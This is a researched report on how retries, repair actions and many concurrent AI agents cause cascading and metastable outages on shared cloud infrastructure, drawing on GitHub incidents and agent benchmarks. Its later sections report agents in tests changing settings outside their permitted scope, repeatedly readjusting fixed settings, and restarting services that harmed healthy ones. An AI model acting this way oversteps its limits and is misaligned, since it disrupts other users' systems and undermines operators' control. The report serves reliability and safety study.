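# Emergent failures when many autonomous agents act at once on shared infrastructure

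## Metastable and cascading failures in cloud systems

When many AI agents act at the same time on the same computer systems, their actions can combine to cause a failure that none of them would have caused alone. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, call online services and, in some cases, repair broken services. Much of that work happens on shared infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, networks, configuration and code that several agents or users depend on and can put load on or change. Each agent has information about its own task, the responses to its own requests and any measurements it can read, but usually not about what the other agents are doing at the same time. Actions that are each reasonable given this limited information can therefore add up to an outage.

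The load that agents put on such systems is growing fast. In an April 2026 availability update, the code-hosting platform GitHub wrote that it had begun a tenfold expansion of capacity in October 2025 and by February was designing for thirty times its current scale, mainly because of agentic software development. Monthly commits (recorded sets of changes to code) then rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). Agents may also take over more of the repair work. The engineer Boris Tane has proposed making them the first responders to every alert, with a human stepping in only when an agent is stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to automating a control system, since operations work consists of control actions that keep a system healthy. Hochstein predicts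 trouble from AI, but the well-documented outages come from ordinary software, whose components time out, retry and switch to backups by fixed rules, so this section starts with those.

### Overload and cascading failure

A server's capacity is the amount of work it can finish per second, and its load is the amount that arrives per second. When load exceeds capacity, the server is overloaded. Overload often reduces goodput, the rate at which a system completes useful work.

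Throughput can stay high while goodput falls to zero. *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, by Brooker of Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the classic case. A short fault lets a queue build up in front of a server. Requests wait longer, and the client programs that sent them time out, meaning that they stop waiting after a fixed limit. Their old requests stay in the queue, so the server works through them at full speed and returns answers that no program is waiting for. Meanwhile, new requests join the back of the queue and time out too.

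In a cascading failure, a problem in one component overloads or breaks others. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, attributes most such failures to server overload and gives an example. One cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second. When a second cluster fails, its traffic moves to the first, which now receives 1,200. The first cluster's servers run out of memory or processor time and some crash, so it completes well under 1,000 requests a second. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, then sends the traffic to other clusters, which become overloaded and fail too. This sequence can take a couple of minutes.

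Once overload has made a service crash, the load may have to fall far below what the service previously handled before it can recover. Suppose a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because by then only a fraction of the servers are up, and each one that restarts is overloaded and crashes again. Google calculates that if one server in ten is healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

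### The stable, vulnerable and metastable states

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave this kind of persistence a name and a common framework. A metastable failure is a bad state that a system's own behaviour sustains after the event that started it has ended. That event, such as a load spike or a loss of capacity, is called the trigger, and the feedback that keeps the system down afterwards is called the sustaining effect. Ordinary overload has no sustaining effect, so throughput recovers when the external shock ends (Haeberlen, *Modeling Metastability*, 2025).

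The framework places a system in one of three states. In the stable state, load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, load is higher and the system normally runs without visible problems, but a temporary overload can push it into the metastable failure state. There, the system is permanently overloaded and goodput is very low, even though the trigger has gone.

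Operators run systems in the vulnerable state because it lets them handle more traffic. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. The operator puts a cache in front of it, a fast store that holds copies of popular items. If the cache answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

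Restarting a failed cache may not end the overload on the database behind it. In a common design, the application looks in the cache first, and if an item is missing, it fetches the item from the database and stores a copy in the cache. When the database is overloaded, it answers too late, so the application times out and stores nothing. The cache therefore stays empty, and requests keep going to the database and overloading it. This loop is the sustaining effect, which keeps the failure going after the trigger, the broken cache, has been repaired.

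Huang and colleagues also derive where the stable state ends. Let C be the system's normal capacity, w_L the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C the largest factor by which feedback can divide the capacity. The system is safe from metastable failure whenever

normal load < C / (w_L × w_C).

In the cache example C is 3,000, and an empty cache divides capacity by ten. Even if nothing multiplies the load, the boundary lies at 300 requests a second, which is exactly what the database could serve with no cache at all. An operator who insisted on the stable state would have to forgo everything the cache adds, or pay for ten times as much database. (Retries enter the formula through w_L, and clients that repeat failed requests without limit leave the system no stable region.)

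Operators routinely choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is much cheaper. Systems also tend to move further into that state over time, because improvements that help only in the common case, such as a better cache hit rate, let a company serve more traffic on the same machines. With a 99% hit rate, losing the cache multiplies the load on the database by a hundred. Charapko, who co-wrote both of the papers that set out the danger, defends the practice in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, provided that operators understand their workloads, design systems to resist triggers and protect the vulnerable components. It is hard to know how vulnerable a given system is, and Huang and colleagues call the usual answer a best guess.

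Their own experiments suggest that a small difference in the trigger can determine whether a system recovers. In one experiment, they ran a replicated database on three servers under a steady 6,200 operations a second, with clients that repeated any operation that timed out. Cutting the main server's processor time by 78% for ten seconds caused a brief dip, but an 80% cut of the same length caused a failure from which the database did not recover. Goodput fell by about 90% and stayed there after the researchers had restored the processor. The database did recover when the 80% cut lasted nine seconds, and when it lasted ten seconds but the normal load was about 30% lower. Vulnerability is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on the size and length of the trigger and on the spare capacity.

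They also tested the cache loop by deleting the most popular items from the cache of a small web application. At low request rates the application recovered even after losing its entire cache, but at higher rates losing only part of it was enough to prevent recovery. The team counted a run as a metastable failure if it had not recovered within an hour, although they expected a cache to refill eventually if even a few requests got through. "Permanent" overload can therefore mean overload that lasts longer than any outage a company could tolerate.

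Brooker thinks the 2021 paper overstates its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about such states. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) that the overload account describes symptoms and misses metastable failures that take other forms. Prediction is still at an early stage. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues show in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) how an engineer can model one service and work out when it becomes vulnerable. A general method for building systems that withstand unknown metastable failures was an open problem when Bronson and colleagues wrote the 2021 paper, and later researchers are still working on parts of it.

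### Metastable failures in public incident reports

The 2021 paper drew on simplified versions of failures at Facebook and gave no figures on how common such failures were elsewhere. To find out, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for a temporary trigger, for work that multiplied or a queue that kept growing after the trigger ended, and for the kinds of repair that metastable failures tend to need. They found 21 cases, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A further case from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked, brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations.

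The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or code release, or undetected bugs. About 35% of incidents involved load spikes, and 45% had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers used load shedding to recover, deliberately refusing or slowing some of the incoming work so that the system could catch up.

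The team distinguished two kinds of trigger in these cases. Load-spike triggers add work, while capacity-decreasing triggers reduce the system's ability to handle its existing work. In an Azure incident in July 2021, light traffic hid a loss of capacity. Engineers had rushed out a release on the Friday before a long holiday weekend, and a bug in it made background tasks use more processor time. When normal traffic returned, it overwhelmed the system. Either kind of trigger is dangerous only if the added load and lost capacity together equal or exceed the headroom, which is the gap between normal capacity and normal load.

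The sustaining feedback also comes in two kinds. Workload amplification raises the load above what users are asking for, either by adding requests, as retries do, or by making requests take more work. At Spotify, engineers responded to one outage by adding detailed logging for failed requests. In the next outage, the logging made each failure take more work to handle and added to the overload. In capacity degradation amplification, overload slows the system, which prolongs the overload, as with the emptied cache.

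The Twitter case is another example, and the team could follow it minute by minute. During a load test on a busy day, requests queued up in a core service. The queued requests took up memory, so the garbage collector, which reclaims memory a program no longer uses, had to work harder. This took processor time away from the requests, and the queue grew. Operators began shedding load at minute 83 and shed more at minute 106. Load then fell more than 20% below its pre-peak level, yet the share of successful requests kept dropping. That share returned to an acceptable level only after a restart.

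The percentages describe 21 public incidents and are a poor guide to cloud failures in general. Companies publish reports mainly on outages that many customers noticed, so mild cases are largely missing. The Twitter failure, for example, never became an outage, and outsiders would not have heard of it. Because the reports vary in detail, the researchers had to rely on judgement, and they marked several cases as merely plausible. They also treated retries and load shedding as signs of metastable failure when searching for incidents, which may partly explain why both are so common in the results. The AWS figure is more informative because it is a share of a known total: Huang and colleagues attribute at least 4 of the provider's 15 major outages in a decade to metastable failure. Fifteen is a small number, but a quarter is a large share for one pattern, especially one that the team calls relatively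 infrequent.

More recent incidents follow a similar pattern. GitHub (2026) reported that on 6 August 2026, a routine deployment briefly took some servers out of use in the system that runs automated jobs for developers. The services were already close to their limits, so when traffic shifted to the remaining sites, it pushed them past capacity and errors spread across several clusters. Engineers reversed the deployment but found that its contents had not caused the failure. They then had to add capacity and throttle incoming work over roughly two hours. As the core services recovered, a bug caused the machines that execute jobs to keep retrying ones that were no longer valid, and the backlog became self-reinforcing. The incident lasted almost eleven hours. GitHub does not call it metastable, and a shortage of capacity may be enough to explain the first hours, but the backlog was a sustaining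 effect. Agents were involved only through the growth in demand, and the components that failed were ordinary software.

### Requests, repairs and code changes by agents

Besides adding to demand, agents retry failed requests, which multiplies load. They try to repair systems with actions such as restarts and failovers (switches to a backup), which can remove capacity when it is scarce. They also change code and configuration, the source of many of the triggers in the 2022 survey.

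Not every failure that follows from these actions is metastable. If two agents make conflicting code changes that break a payment page, reverting one of the changes may fix it. If an agent deletes a database that another agent is using, the data may be lost for good, but no feedback loop sustains the failure. In a metastable failure, a feedback loop keeps the system down under a load it used to handle, even after the trigger is gone. Someone has to break the loop, which in most of the documented cases meant turning work away.

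## How retries turn a brief overload into a lasting outage

Retries helped keep the system down in more than half of the metastable failures in the 2022 survey of cloud incidents. A retry is a repeated attempt at a request that failed or timed out, and a retry storm is an overload sustained by retries. Clients can cause a retry storm even when each follows a sensible rule, because retries add very little load on a normal day but a lot when most requests are failing.

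### How attempts multiply

Many failures last only a moment, as when a connection drops or a server restarts, and a second attempt usually succeeds. Suppose an agent needs ten calls to finish a task, and each attempt at a call independently has a 2% chance of failing. Without retries, at least one call fails in about 18% of tasks. If the agent retries each failed call once, only about 0.4% of tasks have a call that fails twice, and the total number of calls rises by 2%.

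The benefit of retrying depends on failures being independent. If a call failed because the server is overloaded, a retry goes to the same overloaded server and adds to its load.

Retries also multiply when software is built in layers, as most large services are. An application calls a gateway, the gateway calls a service, and the service calls a database. If each of n layers makes up to a attempts, one user request can become a^n requests at the bottom. Three layers with three attempts each can produce 27. An agent that responds to the final error by trying again, for up to three attempts in total, adds a fourth layer and raises the maximum to 81. Users can add another layer by repeating failed requests by hand, as GitHub reported they could after about 8,500 automated code reviews timed out on 5 May 2026.

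The maximum occurs only when every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, and each request gets at most N attempts, the average number of attempts per request is (1 − p^N) / (1 − p). The table applies this formula to the example.

| Share of attempts that fail | One layer (up to 3) | Three layers (up to 27) | Three layers and an agent (up to 81) |
|---|---|---|---|
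| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 23.8 | 55.7 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 | 81 |

On an ordinary day, an engineer watching the system cannot tell these designs apart, because they all send about 1% more traffic than a system without retries. The extra layers make little difference even when half of all attempts fail. They add substantial load only when nearly all attempts fail, when the server is least able to handle it.

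Retries can also hide a fault until it has grown. In August 2025, connections between GitHub's load balancers and its search servers began to fail intermittently. Retries masked the problem at first, according to GitHub, but retry queues eventually overwhelmed the load balancers. Up to 75% of searches failed at the peak of the incident.

A client may fail to slow down even when its programmers planned for overload. In the May 2026 incident, GitHub was starting extra virtual machines in one region and hit an internal rate limit. The software had backoff logic, which makes a client wait longer after a failure, but the response code it received did not trigger that logic. About 13.5% of the jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

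### Why the trap needs wasted work

A system can recover under a heavy load of retries if it finishes useful work faster than new work arrives. Suppose a server can handle 35 requests per time step while 30 new ones arrive. If it could recognise and discard duplicates without using any of that capacity, it would answer 35 different requests per step. A backlog of 1,000 would then shrink by five per step and clear in 200 steps, however often clients repeated their requests.

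A firm limit on attempts also prevents the trap if the normal load is low enough. With three attempts allowed per request, retries can at most triple the load, so this server is safe if fewer than 35/3, or about 11.7, new requests arrive per step. (This is the boundary formula from the previous section, with a load factor of three and no loss of capacity.) To stay below that limit, the operator would have to leave two-thirds of the server's capacity idle on a normal day.

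Retries can keep a system overloaded at a load it normally handles only if the server spends capacity on useless work, such as answering requests whose senders have given up or processing duplicates of requests it has already answered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated the effect of duplicates using a server and a single program that stands in for all the clients. The server handles up to 35 requests per step, including duplicates, in order of arrival. The client program sends 30 new requests per step and repeats each one every four steps until it receives an answer.

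The researchers give a cutoff for the number of pending requests, and simple arithmetic shows where it comes from. If P requests are pending and their retries are spread evenly over time, the client program sends P/4 retries a step. The server can keep up as long as

30 + P/4 ≤ 35, which means P ≤ (35 − 30) × 4 = 20.

When more than 20 requests are pending, new requests and retries together exceed the server's capacity. This cutoff equals the server's spare capacity multiplied by the time between retries. If the normal load rises from 30 to 34, the cutoff falls from 20 to 4, although the server still looks healthy. At the original load of 30, having clients wait eight steps between attempts instead of four doubles the cutoff to 40.

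The system can still recover after crossing the cutoff. The client program may not yet have retried the newest pending requests, and most of the server's answers may still be going to requests it hasn't answered before. Each of these answers completes a pending request and prevents further retries of it. Recovery depends on whether the server can complete enough pending requests before duplicates fill its queue.

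Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared two temporary surges in new requests, one on each side of that divide. The server had the same capacity and normal load in both runs. After the safe surge, the number of pending requests rose and then fell back. Goodput rose briefly because the server used its spare capacity on the extra requests. After the unsafe surge, the backlog kept growing and goodput collapsed, even though new requests had returned to 30 a step.

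The unsafe surge sustains itself through repeated requests. The server handles 35 items a step, so a queue of more than 140 takes over four steps to clear, and the client program will repeat the requests at the back of it. Once it is sending every request twice, 30 new requests and 30 duplicates arrive each step. About half of the 35 items the server handles are then duplicates, so it gives a first answer to only 17 or 18 requests a step, and the queue and the waits grow. When a wait passes eight steps, the client program sends a third copy, and the server gives only about 12 first answers a step.

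The server can prevent this without added capacity by keeping retries in a separate queue and serving new requests first. It can then answer all 30 new requests in time and use its remaining capacity on the backlog. Load shedding, the usual response, would also relieve the server, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is in how the two components schedule their work.

The model assumes an unlimited queue and clients that never give up, but real clients usually stop after a few attempts. The researchers note that a finite number of retries does not remove the danger. This agrees with the formula above, which shows that a server near its limit can fail even if clients only double or triple the load.

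### GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026

An outage at GitHub in August 2026 involved two separate sets of retries. One kept part of the service down for more than four hours after most of the site had recovered. The outage lasted 7 hours 47 minutes, from 13:28 to 21:15 UTC (GitHub, 2026). At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of the downloads of archives and raw files.

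The outage began when traffic reached a new high at a data centre in the central United States. Each service there runs with a sidecar, a helper program that handles its network traffic. One sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests, but GitHub's automatic scaling policy tracked only the load on the service, so it added no capacity. The overload spread until four load-balancer machines reached their limit on network flows. Those machines were part of the path many services use to check who a user is, so logins and other authenticated requests slowed down or failed across the site.

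GitHub's gateways then made the overload worse by retrying failed authentication requests, which put more traffic on the internal load balancers. Engineers moved some of the traffic to a data centre in Northern Virginia and simultaneously paused the load-balancing software on all four exhausted machines. Services immediately began to recover broadly, and most were working again by 16:36.

Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took longer to recover because of a bug in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Slow replies from one internal address triggered the bug, which could turn a single failed request for an access token into a loop of many more requests. Traffic to the Copilot token service rose from its normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000, and the service did not fully recover until 21:02. Meanwhile, the remaining failures affected only certain applications, and Copilot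 kept working through GitHub's command-line tool and its own app.

GitHub could not fix the editor on users' machines in the middle of an outage, so its engineers had to counter the bug from the server side, as Hochstein (2026) points out in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*. They cut back the gateways' retries, refused token requests at the load balancers, and then let traffic return gradually at one site after another. Hochstein also notes that retries, which are meant to make a system more reliable, here added load to one that was already overloaded.

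The last hours of the outage fit the definition of a metastable failure. The data centre where the trouble started had recovered, but the token service remained overloaded because failed requests kept triggering retries. The earlier hours are harder to classify because traffic was still high and capacity was still short. Scraping attacks on GitHub's download addresses also slowed the recovery. GitHub published its report on the day of the outage. Hochstein would have preferred a preliminary report followed by a fuller one that explained how the engineers found the causes.

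The retries in this outage came from ordinary client code. The gateways followed retry rules that engineers had written, and VS Code had a programming error. GitHub's report does not describe any AI model deciding to try again.

### Too little capacity, or collapse under load

GitHub and an outside engineer disagreed about what the fault was. Three days after the outage, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, wrote that this incident and the one on 6 August were "capacity failures at their core". GitHub had not scaled critical components before demand exceeded their limits. He added that no code or configuration change had caused either outage. The incident report mentions a misconfigured scaling policy, which is compatible with his account if the policy had been wrong for some time and became harmful only when traffic grew.

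*GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) reprints a reply in which Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who has written about how Google handles overload, calls this the wrong way to think about the problem. He argues that no system has infinite capacity, and that a large one will always be overloaded somewhere while most of it is idle. In his view, the root cause is therefore that GitHub's system collapses when demand exceeds capacity instead of losing performance gradually. He says an overloaded component should reject its least important traffic, and clients should respond to a rejection by slowing down instead of retrying.

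Each explanation fits a different part of the outage. More capacity, or a scaling policy that took the sidecar into account, might well have prevented the first overload. Extra capacity would have been a poor defence against the VS Code bug, because the token service would have needed about ten times its normal capacity to keep up with the repeated requests. The engineers ended that part of the outage by refusing requests, doing manually what Forero Cuervo recommends.

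GitHub later moved towards this view in its availability report for August. It described the core weakness as the sidecar's failure to scale "together with our retry behavior", and acknowledged that it had not limited clients tightly enough to stop a partial failure from growing. GitHub plans to correct the scaling policies and review retry limits in gateways and clients.

Capacity still matters because it determines how large a disturbance a system can absorb. In the simulation, the number of pending requests the server could tolerate was proportional to its spare capacity. A company whose traffic grows faster than its servers loses this spare capacity first, and may not notice until something else goes wrong.

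### How much of the load comes from agents

GitHub's margin was shrinking quickly. If requests doubled between April and August, as monthly commits did, a component that ran at half its capacity in April would have been full by August unless GitHub had expanded it. The growth then accelerated. At the company's conference in late October, GitHub gave a figure of 7.38 billion commits a month, which Willison (2026) reported along with 220 million merged pull requests a month. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes.)

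GitHub (2026) attributes its growth mainly to agents, and its April update dated the sharp rise in their work to the second half of December 2025. According to the update, such growth strains many systems at once because a single pull request can involve a dozen of them, including file storage, search, permissions, notifications and databases. Small inefficiencies then compound as queues lengthen and retries add traffic.

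Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The number they started each month rose roughly sixfold over that period, to about 110 million. These figures imply that agents accounted for somewhat more than half of the total increase in pull requests. The rest of the increase was also large, so GitHub would have had to expand even without agents.

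GitHub sells coding agents and has a commercial interest in showing that developers use them, but independent research also finds wide use. *Agentic Much* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as commits that name an agent as co-author, and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. That figure doesn't show how much each project uses them.

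Neither these numbers nor the incident report gives the share of the 17 August traffic peak that came from agents. Agents may have been part of the trigger by helping to push GitHub's servers towards their limits, but the feedback that followed came from other software. Some overloads at GitHub have had other causes. In April, its search system stopped returning results after an overload that the company thought was probably due to a botnet attack.

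### Do AI agents retry wastefully?

There is little evidence on how AI agents behave when calls fail. *ReAct Retry Waste Analysis*, a small program with published code, reports that 90.8% of an agent's retries are wasted on errors that no retry can fix. ReAct is a common agent design in which a language model reasons about a task, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats.

The program runs 200 tasks. Its ReAct agent sometimes calls a tool that does not exist. The program uses a single retry counter for all errors, so the agent keeps trying until it runs out of retries. The accompanying article, *Your ReAct Agent Is Wasting 90% of Its Retries*, counts 466 wasted retries. It counts none in an alternative design, where the model chooses only the type of step and ordinary code looks up the tool in a fixed table.

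The 90.8% comes from a simulation that gives the same numbers each time it starts from the same settings. It shows that an agent with one retry counter for all errors can waste most of its retries, but not how often deployed models ask for missing tools. The result also has limited relevance to shared infrastructure, because a request for a missing tool fails inside the agent's own program, before anything reaches an outside service. The extra load falls mainly on the company that runs the language model, since each new attempt needs another response from the model.

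For shared infrastructure, it matters more how often agents repeat calls that do reach an overloaded server, but no one appears to have published measurements of this for deployed agents. Agents could handle overload better than ordinary clients, because a language model can read an error message and then wait, use another service or report the problem to a person, whereas the VS Code bug only produced more requests.

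But agents can retry in ways that are hard for a server to recognise. An agent whose search times out may reword it and send it again. The server treats this as a new request, so a rule that serves new requests before retries would put it at the front. An agent may also give up on a task and start over. If it does so after the last of ten calls fails, it repeats nine calls that had already succeeded, and those may go to services that were healthy until then.

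## How repair actions can keep a system broken

Remediations are actions meant to fix a failing system, such as restarts, failovers and changes of capacity. Like retries, they can prolong the failure. Two agents can keep reversing each other's remediations, and even a single program can keep a system down if it removes old capacity before the new capacity is ready.

### Two agents that undo each other

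Suppose a service receives 650 units of load and each server can handle 100. With N servers, utilisation is 6.5/N. A performance agent adds a server whenever utilisation is above 60%, and a cost agent removes one whenever it is below 70%.

| Servers | Utilisation | Performance agent | Cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72% | adds one | does nothing |
| 10 | 65% | adds one | removes one |
| 11 | 59% | does nothing | removes one |

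The performance agent needs at least 11 servers and the cost agent accepts at most 9. No number satisfies both, so they keep undoing each other's changes as long as the load stays at 650. More accurate measurements or a more capable model would not help, because each agent already does what its owner asked.

The owners can end the loop by changing the thresholds. If the cost agent removed servers only below 50% utilisation, neither agent would act when there were 11, 12 or 13 servers. A small gap between the thresholds may not be enough, because servers come in whole units. If the performance agent added servers above 62% and the cost agent removed them below 60%, the loop would end only at between 10.5 and 10.8 servers, and no whole number falls in that range.

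In this example the loop wastes money but causes no outage, since even nine servers can carry the load. Larger steps are more dangerous. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at the networking company Cisco, describes a hypothetical case in which a performance agent doubles a database's capacity. A cost agent mistakes the extra capacity for waste and starts merging databases, while a third agent routes more traffic through them. Two minutes later the database layer is down. The real outages he cites as precedents involved ordinary automation.

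### A cluster that kept putting its workers to sleep

Repairs can also fail when all the goals are compatible and a good state is within reach. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used an internal report to analyse one such incident, which ordinary software caused at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users.

The cluster manager is a component that must keep a minimum number of servers, called workers, active. Active workers share the incoming requests, so each gets more work when fewer are active. Each active worker regularly sends the manager a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is running. If no heartbeat arrives within a time limit, the manager sends that worker a command to sleep and an idle worker a command to wake up.

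Two facts made this rule dangerous. An overloaded worker could miss its heartbeats, for example because serving requests left no processor time for sending them. Waking up also took longer than going to sleep, since it could involve setting up a virtual machine. The failure then unfolded in steps:

1. Some workers crashed, and the survivors became overloaded with their share of the requests.
2. The manager noticed the missing heartbeats and sent wake-up commands to idle workers.
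3. Before the new workers were ready, the overloaded survivors missed heartbeats too. The manager put them to sleep, which took effect almost at once, and ordered more replacements.
4. The first replacements woke up to find few other workers active. They became overloaded, missed their own heartbeats and went back to sleep.

The number of active workers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed machines had recovered.

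A hypothetical example shows why the cluster could not recover. Suppose it is meant to have ten active workers and needs at least eight to handle the load. The manager puts a worker to sleep after 10 seconds without a heartbeat, and waking a replacement takes 60 seconds. After the crashes, three replacements become active at time 0 and seven more at 20 seconds. The first three are overloaded and send no heartbeats, so the manager puts them to sleep at 10 seconds, and their replacements become active at 70. The seven are overloaded too, so they are put to sleep at 30 seconds and replaced at 90. This pattern repeats every 70 seconds, and the ten workers are never active together. If the seven had become active at 5 seconds instead of 20, all ten would have shared the load, sent their heartbeats and stayed active.

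More idle machines would not have helped, because the manager was already ordering enough replacements. The trouble was that it treated overloaded workers as dead and removed them when the cluster needed them most. (Automatic health checks at AWS have also taken working capacity out of service during an outage.)

### Delaying the sleep command

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a new cluster manager that avoids the oscillation. Their design relies only on the fact that sleep commands remove capacity and wake-up commands add it, so the manager should hold back sleep commands until wake-up commands have taken effect. This does not require knowing that overload delays heartbeats.

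When a worker's heartbeat is late, the new manager looks for an idle worker. If there is one, the manager wakes it and marks the silent worker as "snoozing". A snoozing worker keeps serving requests if it can, and receives the sleep command only after a delay. If there is no idle worker, the silent one stays in service as "pending timeout" until its heartbeat returns or a replacement becomes available. The manager also keeps a list of workers that are still waking up, so it does not try to wake the same one twice.

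The delay has to satisfy

sleep delay > wake-up time + heartbeat timeout.

The delay must be longer than the wake-up time plus one timeout, which is 70 seconds with the numbers above. A delay only slightly longer than the wake-up time would ensure that each worker's own replacement arrives before it leaves. Other replacements might still be on their way, because the manager can notice different missing workers up to one timeout apart. With a 65-second delay, for example, a worker could go to sleep at 65 seconds even though a replacement ordered at 9 seconds would not be ready until 69. The remaining workers could then be overloaded again and miss more heartbeats.

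The researchers proved that the new manager always restores the required number of workers if crashes eventually stop, commands arrive reliably, and overload ends as soon as enough workers are active. Engineers must also estimate the wake-up time in advance. If virtual machines start more slowly than usual during a large outage, the delay may be too short. The delay also leaves a worker that really is faulty in service for more than a minute.

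The team also simulated the original design with 40 workers. A thousand runs took about three minutes and clearly showed the risk of oscillation. However, the simulation included the rule that overloaded workers miss heartbeats, and engineers may not know this rule before an incident. Farahbakhsh and colleagues mention another outage in which the missing fact was temperature. After an air-conditioning failure, a program put an overheating server to sleep. The load balancer classified the server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

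### AI agents that repair systems

An AI agent in the cluster manager's place could investigate why the heartbeats were missing before putting anything to sleep, but it could also make the same mistake faster and in more places. Several companies already sell agents for this kind of work, called site reliability engineering. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists products including AWS DevOps Agent, Azure SRE Agent and Devin Oncall.

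Companies have said more publicly about who responds first to a failure than about who may change a live system. The makers of Devin Oncall advertise that it answers alerts first and escalates to a human when needed. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes the company's model, Claude, as the first responder to failures in its software build and test pipeline. When an engineer asked why about 44 tests were not running, Claude traced the problem to a feature that someone had switched on that morning. Diagnosing a problem in an internal tool is much less risky than restarting a service that customers depend on. An agent can act without approval only if its operator gives it permission, and no one appears to have published how many companies do.

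Clark and colleagues tested agents that did have those permissions, giving them 90 problems on live test systems. The agents made successful repairs in 40.4% to 78.5% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. Some of the problems were metastable failures. In one, the researchers set a time limit of 50 milliseconds, allowed 30 retries and sent 3,000 requests a second, then briefly slowed the processors to start a retry storm. Agents reliably found the fault in the application, but in the metastable problems, no agent identified both of the parts whose interaction kept the failure going.

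When agents misdiagnosed a fault, they still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, partly because they kept observing it and trying again. Retrying is useful on a test system, but on shared infrastructure each failed attempt is another change that other users have to cope with. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex, most often changed the system with a command that restarts services. A restart ended the metastable failure at Twitter, but during an overload it can also remove capacity that the remaining servers need.

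One remedy is to undo a failed repair before trying the next. The repair system in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this, and Clark and colleagues credit the feature for the system's 78.5% success rate, the highest in their test. Undoing a repair is safe only if nothing else has changed in the meantime. If a second agent has since adjusted the same setting, restoring the old value also erases that agent's work.

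### Repairs that do not last

A repair can look successful and fail minutes later. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) therefore kept traffic running for three minutes after each agent finished. They also restarted the affected service or repeated the event that set off the fault, and failed any agent that changed something outside its permitted scope. In 3,000 trials on 20 tasks with recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials.

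Of the 1,948 failures, 782 involved a change that was in place when the agent finished but did not survive the restart or the repeated event. In 448, the agent had changed a setting that was off limits, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. (A trial could count in both groups.)

Agents also had trouble knowing when to stop. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials still failed. About half of these failed only because the service had not recovered, often due to a remaining backlog or damaged records. Nearly all the others broke a safety rule, in many cases because the agent kept adjusting settings it had already fixed. An agent can therefore undo its own repair even when no other agent interferes.

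Agents that made no further changes after a complete fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that kept making changes. This gap probably overstates the harm of further changes, since agents have more reason to keep working when a system is not recovering. Letting the models reason for longer helped little. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest.

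Fu and colleagues also cite research that measures diagnosis and repair separately. In one experiment, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. In another, on live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

### Checking a repair before it runs

An operator can also test an agent's proposed repair before applying it to the live system. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of repairing a test application across five kinds of fault. In the first, a language model about as capable as GPT-4 carried out its repairs directly. In the second, fixed rules chose the action. The third limited the model to five types of action, and the fourth, called GuardedAct, also simulated each action and sent risky ones to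 a person.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Limited actions | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Failed repairs successfully reversed | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

The fixed rules did almost as much damage as the unsupervised model, so the danger is not specific to AI. Direct repair did worst on a memory leak, where the model restarted a service and disrupted three others that depended on it.

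GuardedAct decides whether to ask a person by calculating a score for each action:

score = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r).

Here B is the damage that the simulation predicts, weighted by how much traffic each affected service carries. B_max is the largest predicted damage among the actions under consideration, and r is how easily engineers can reverse that type of action. Cai and colleagues set r at 0.90 for reversing a configuration change and 0.10 for a restart. An action runs automatically if it scores at least 0.6, so a restart qualifies only if its predicted damage is at most about 44% of the maximum. Because the score depends on that maximum, a harmful restart can still run automatically if another action is predicted to do much more damage.

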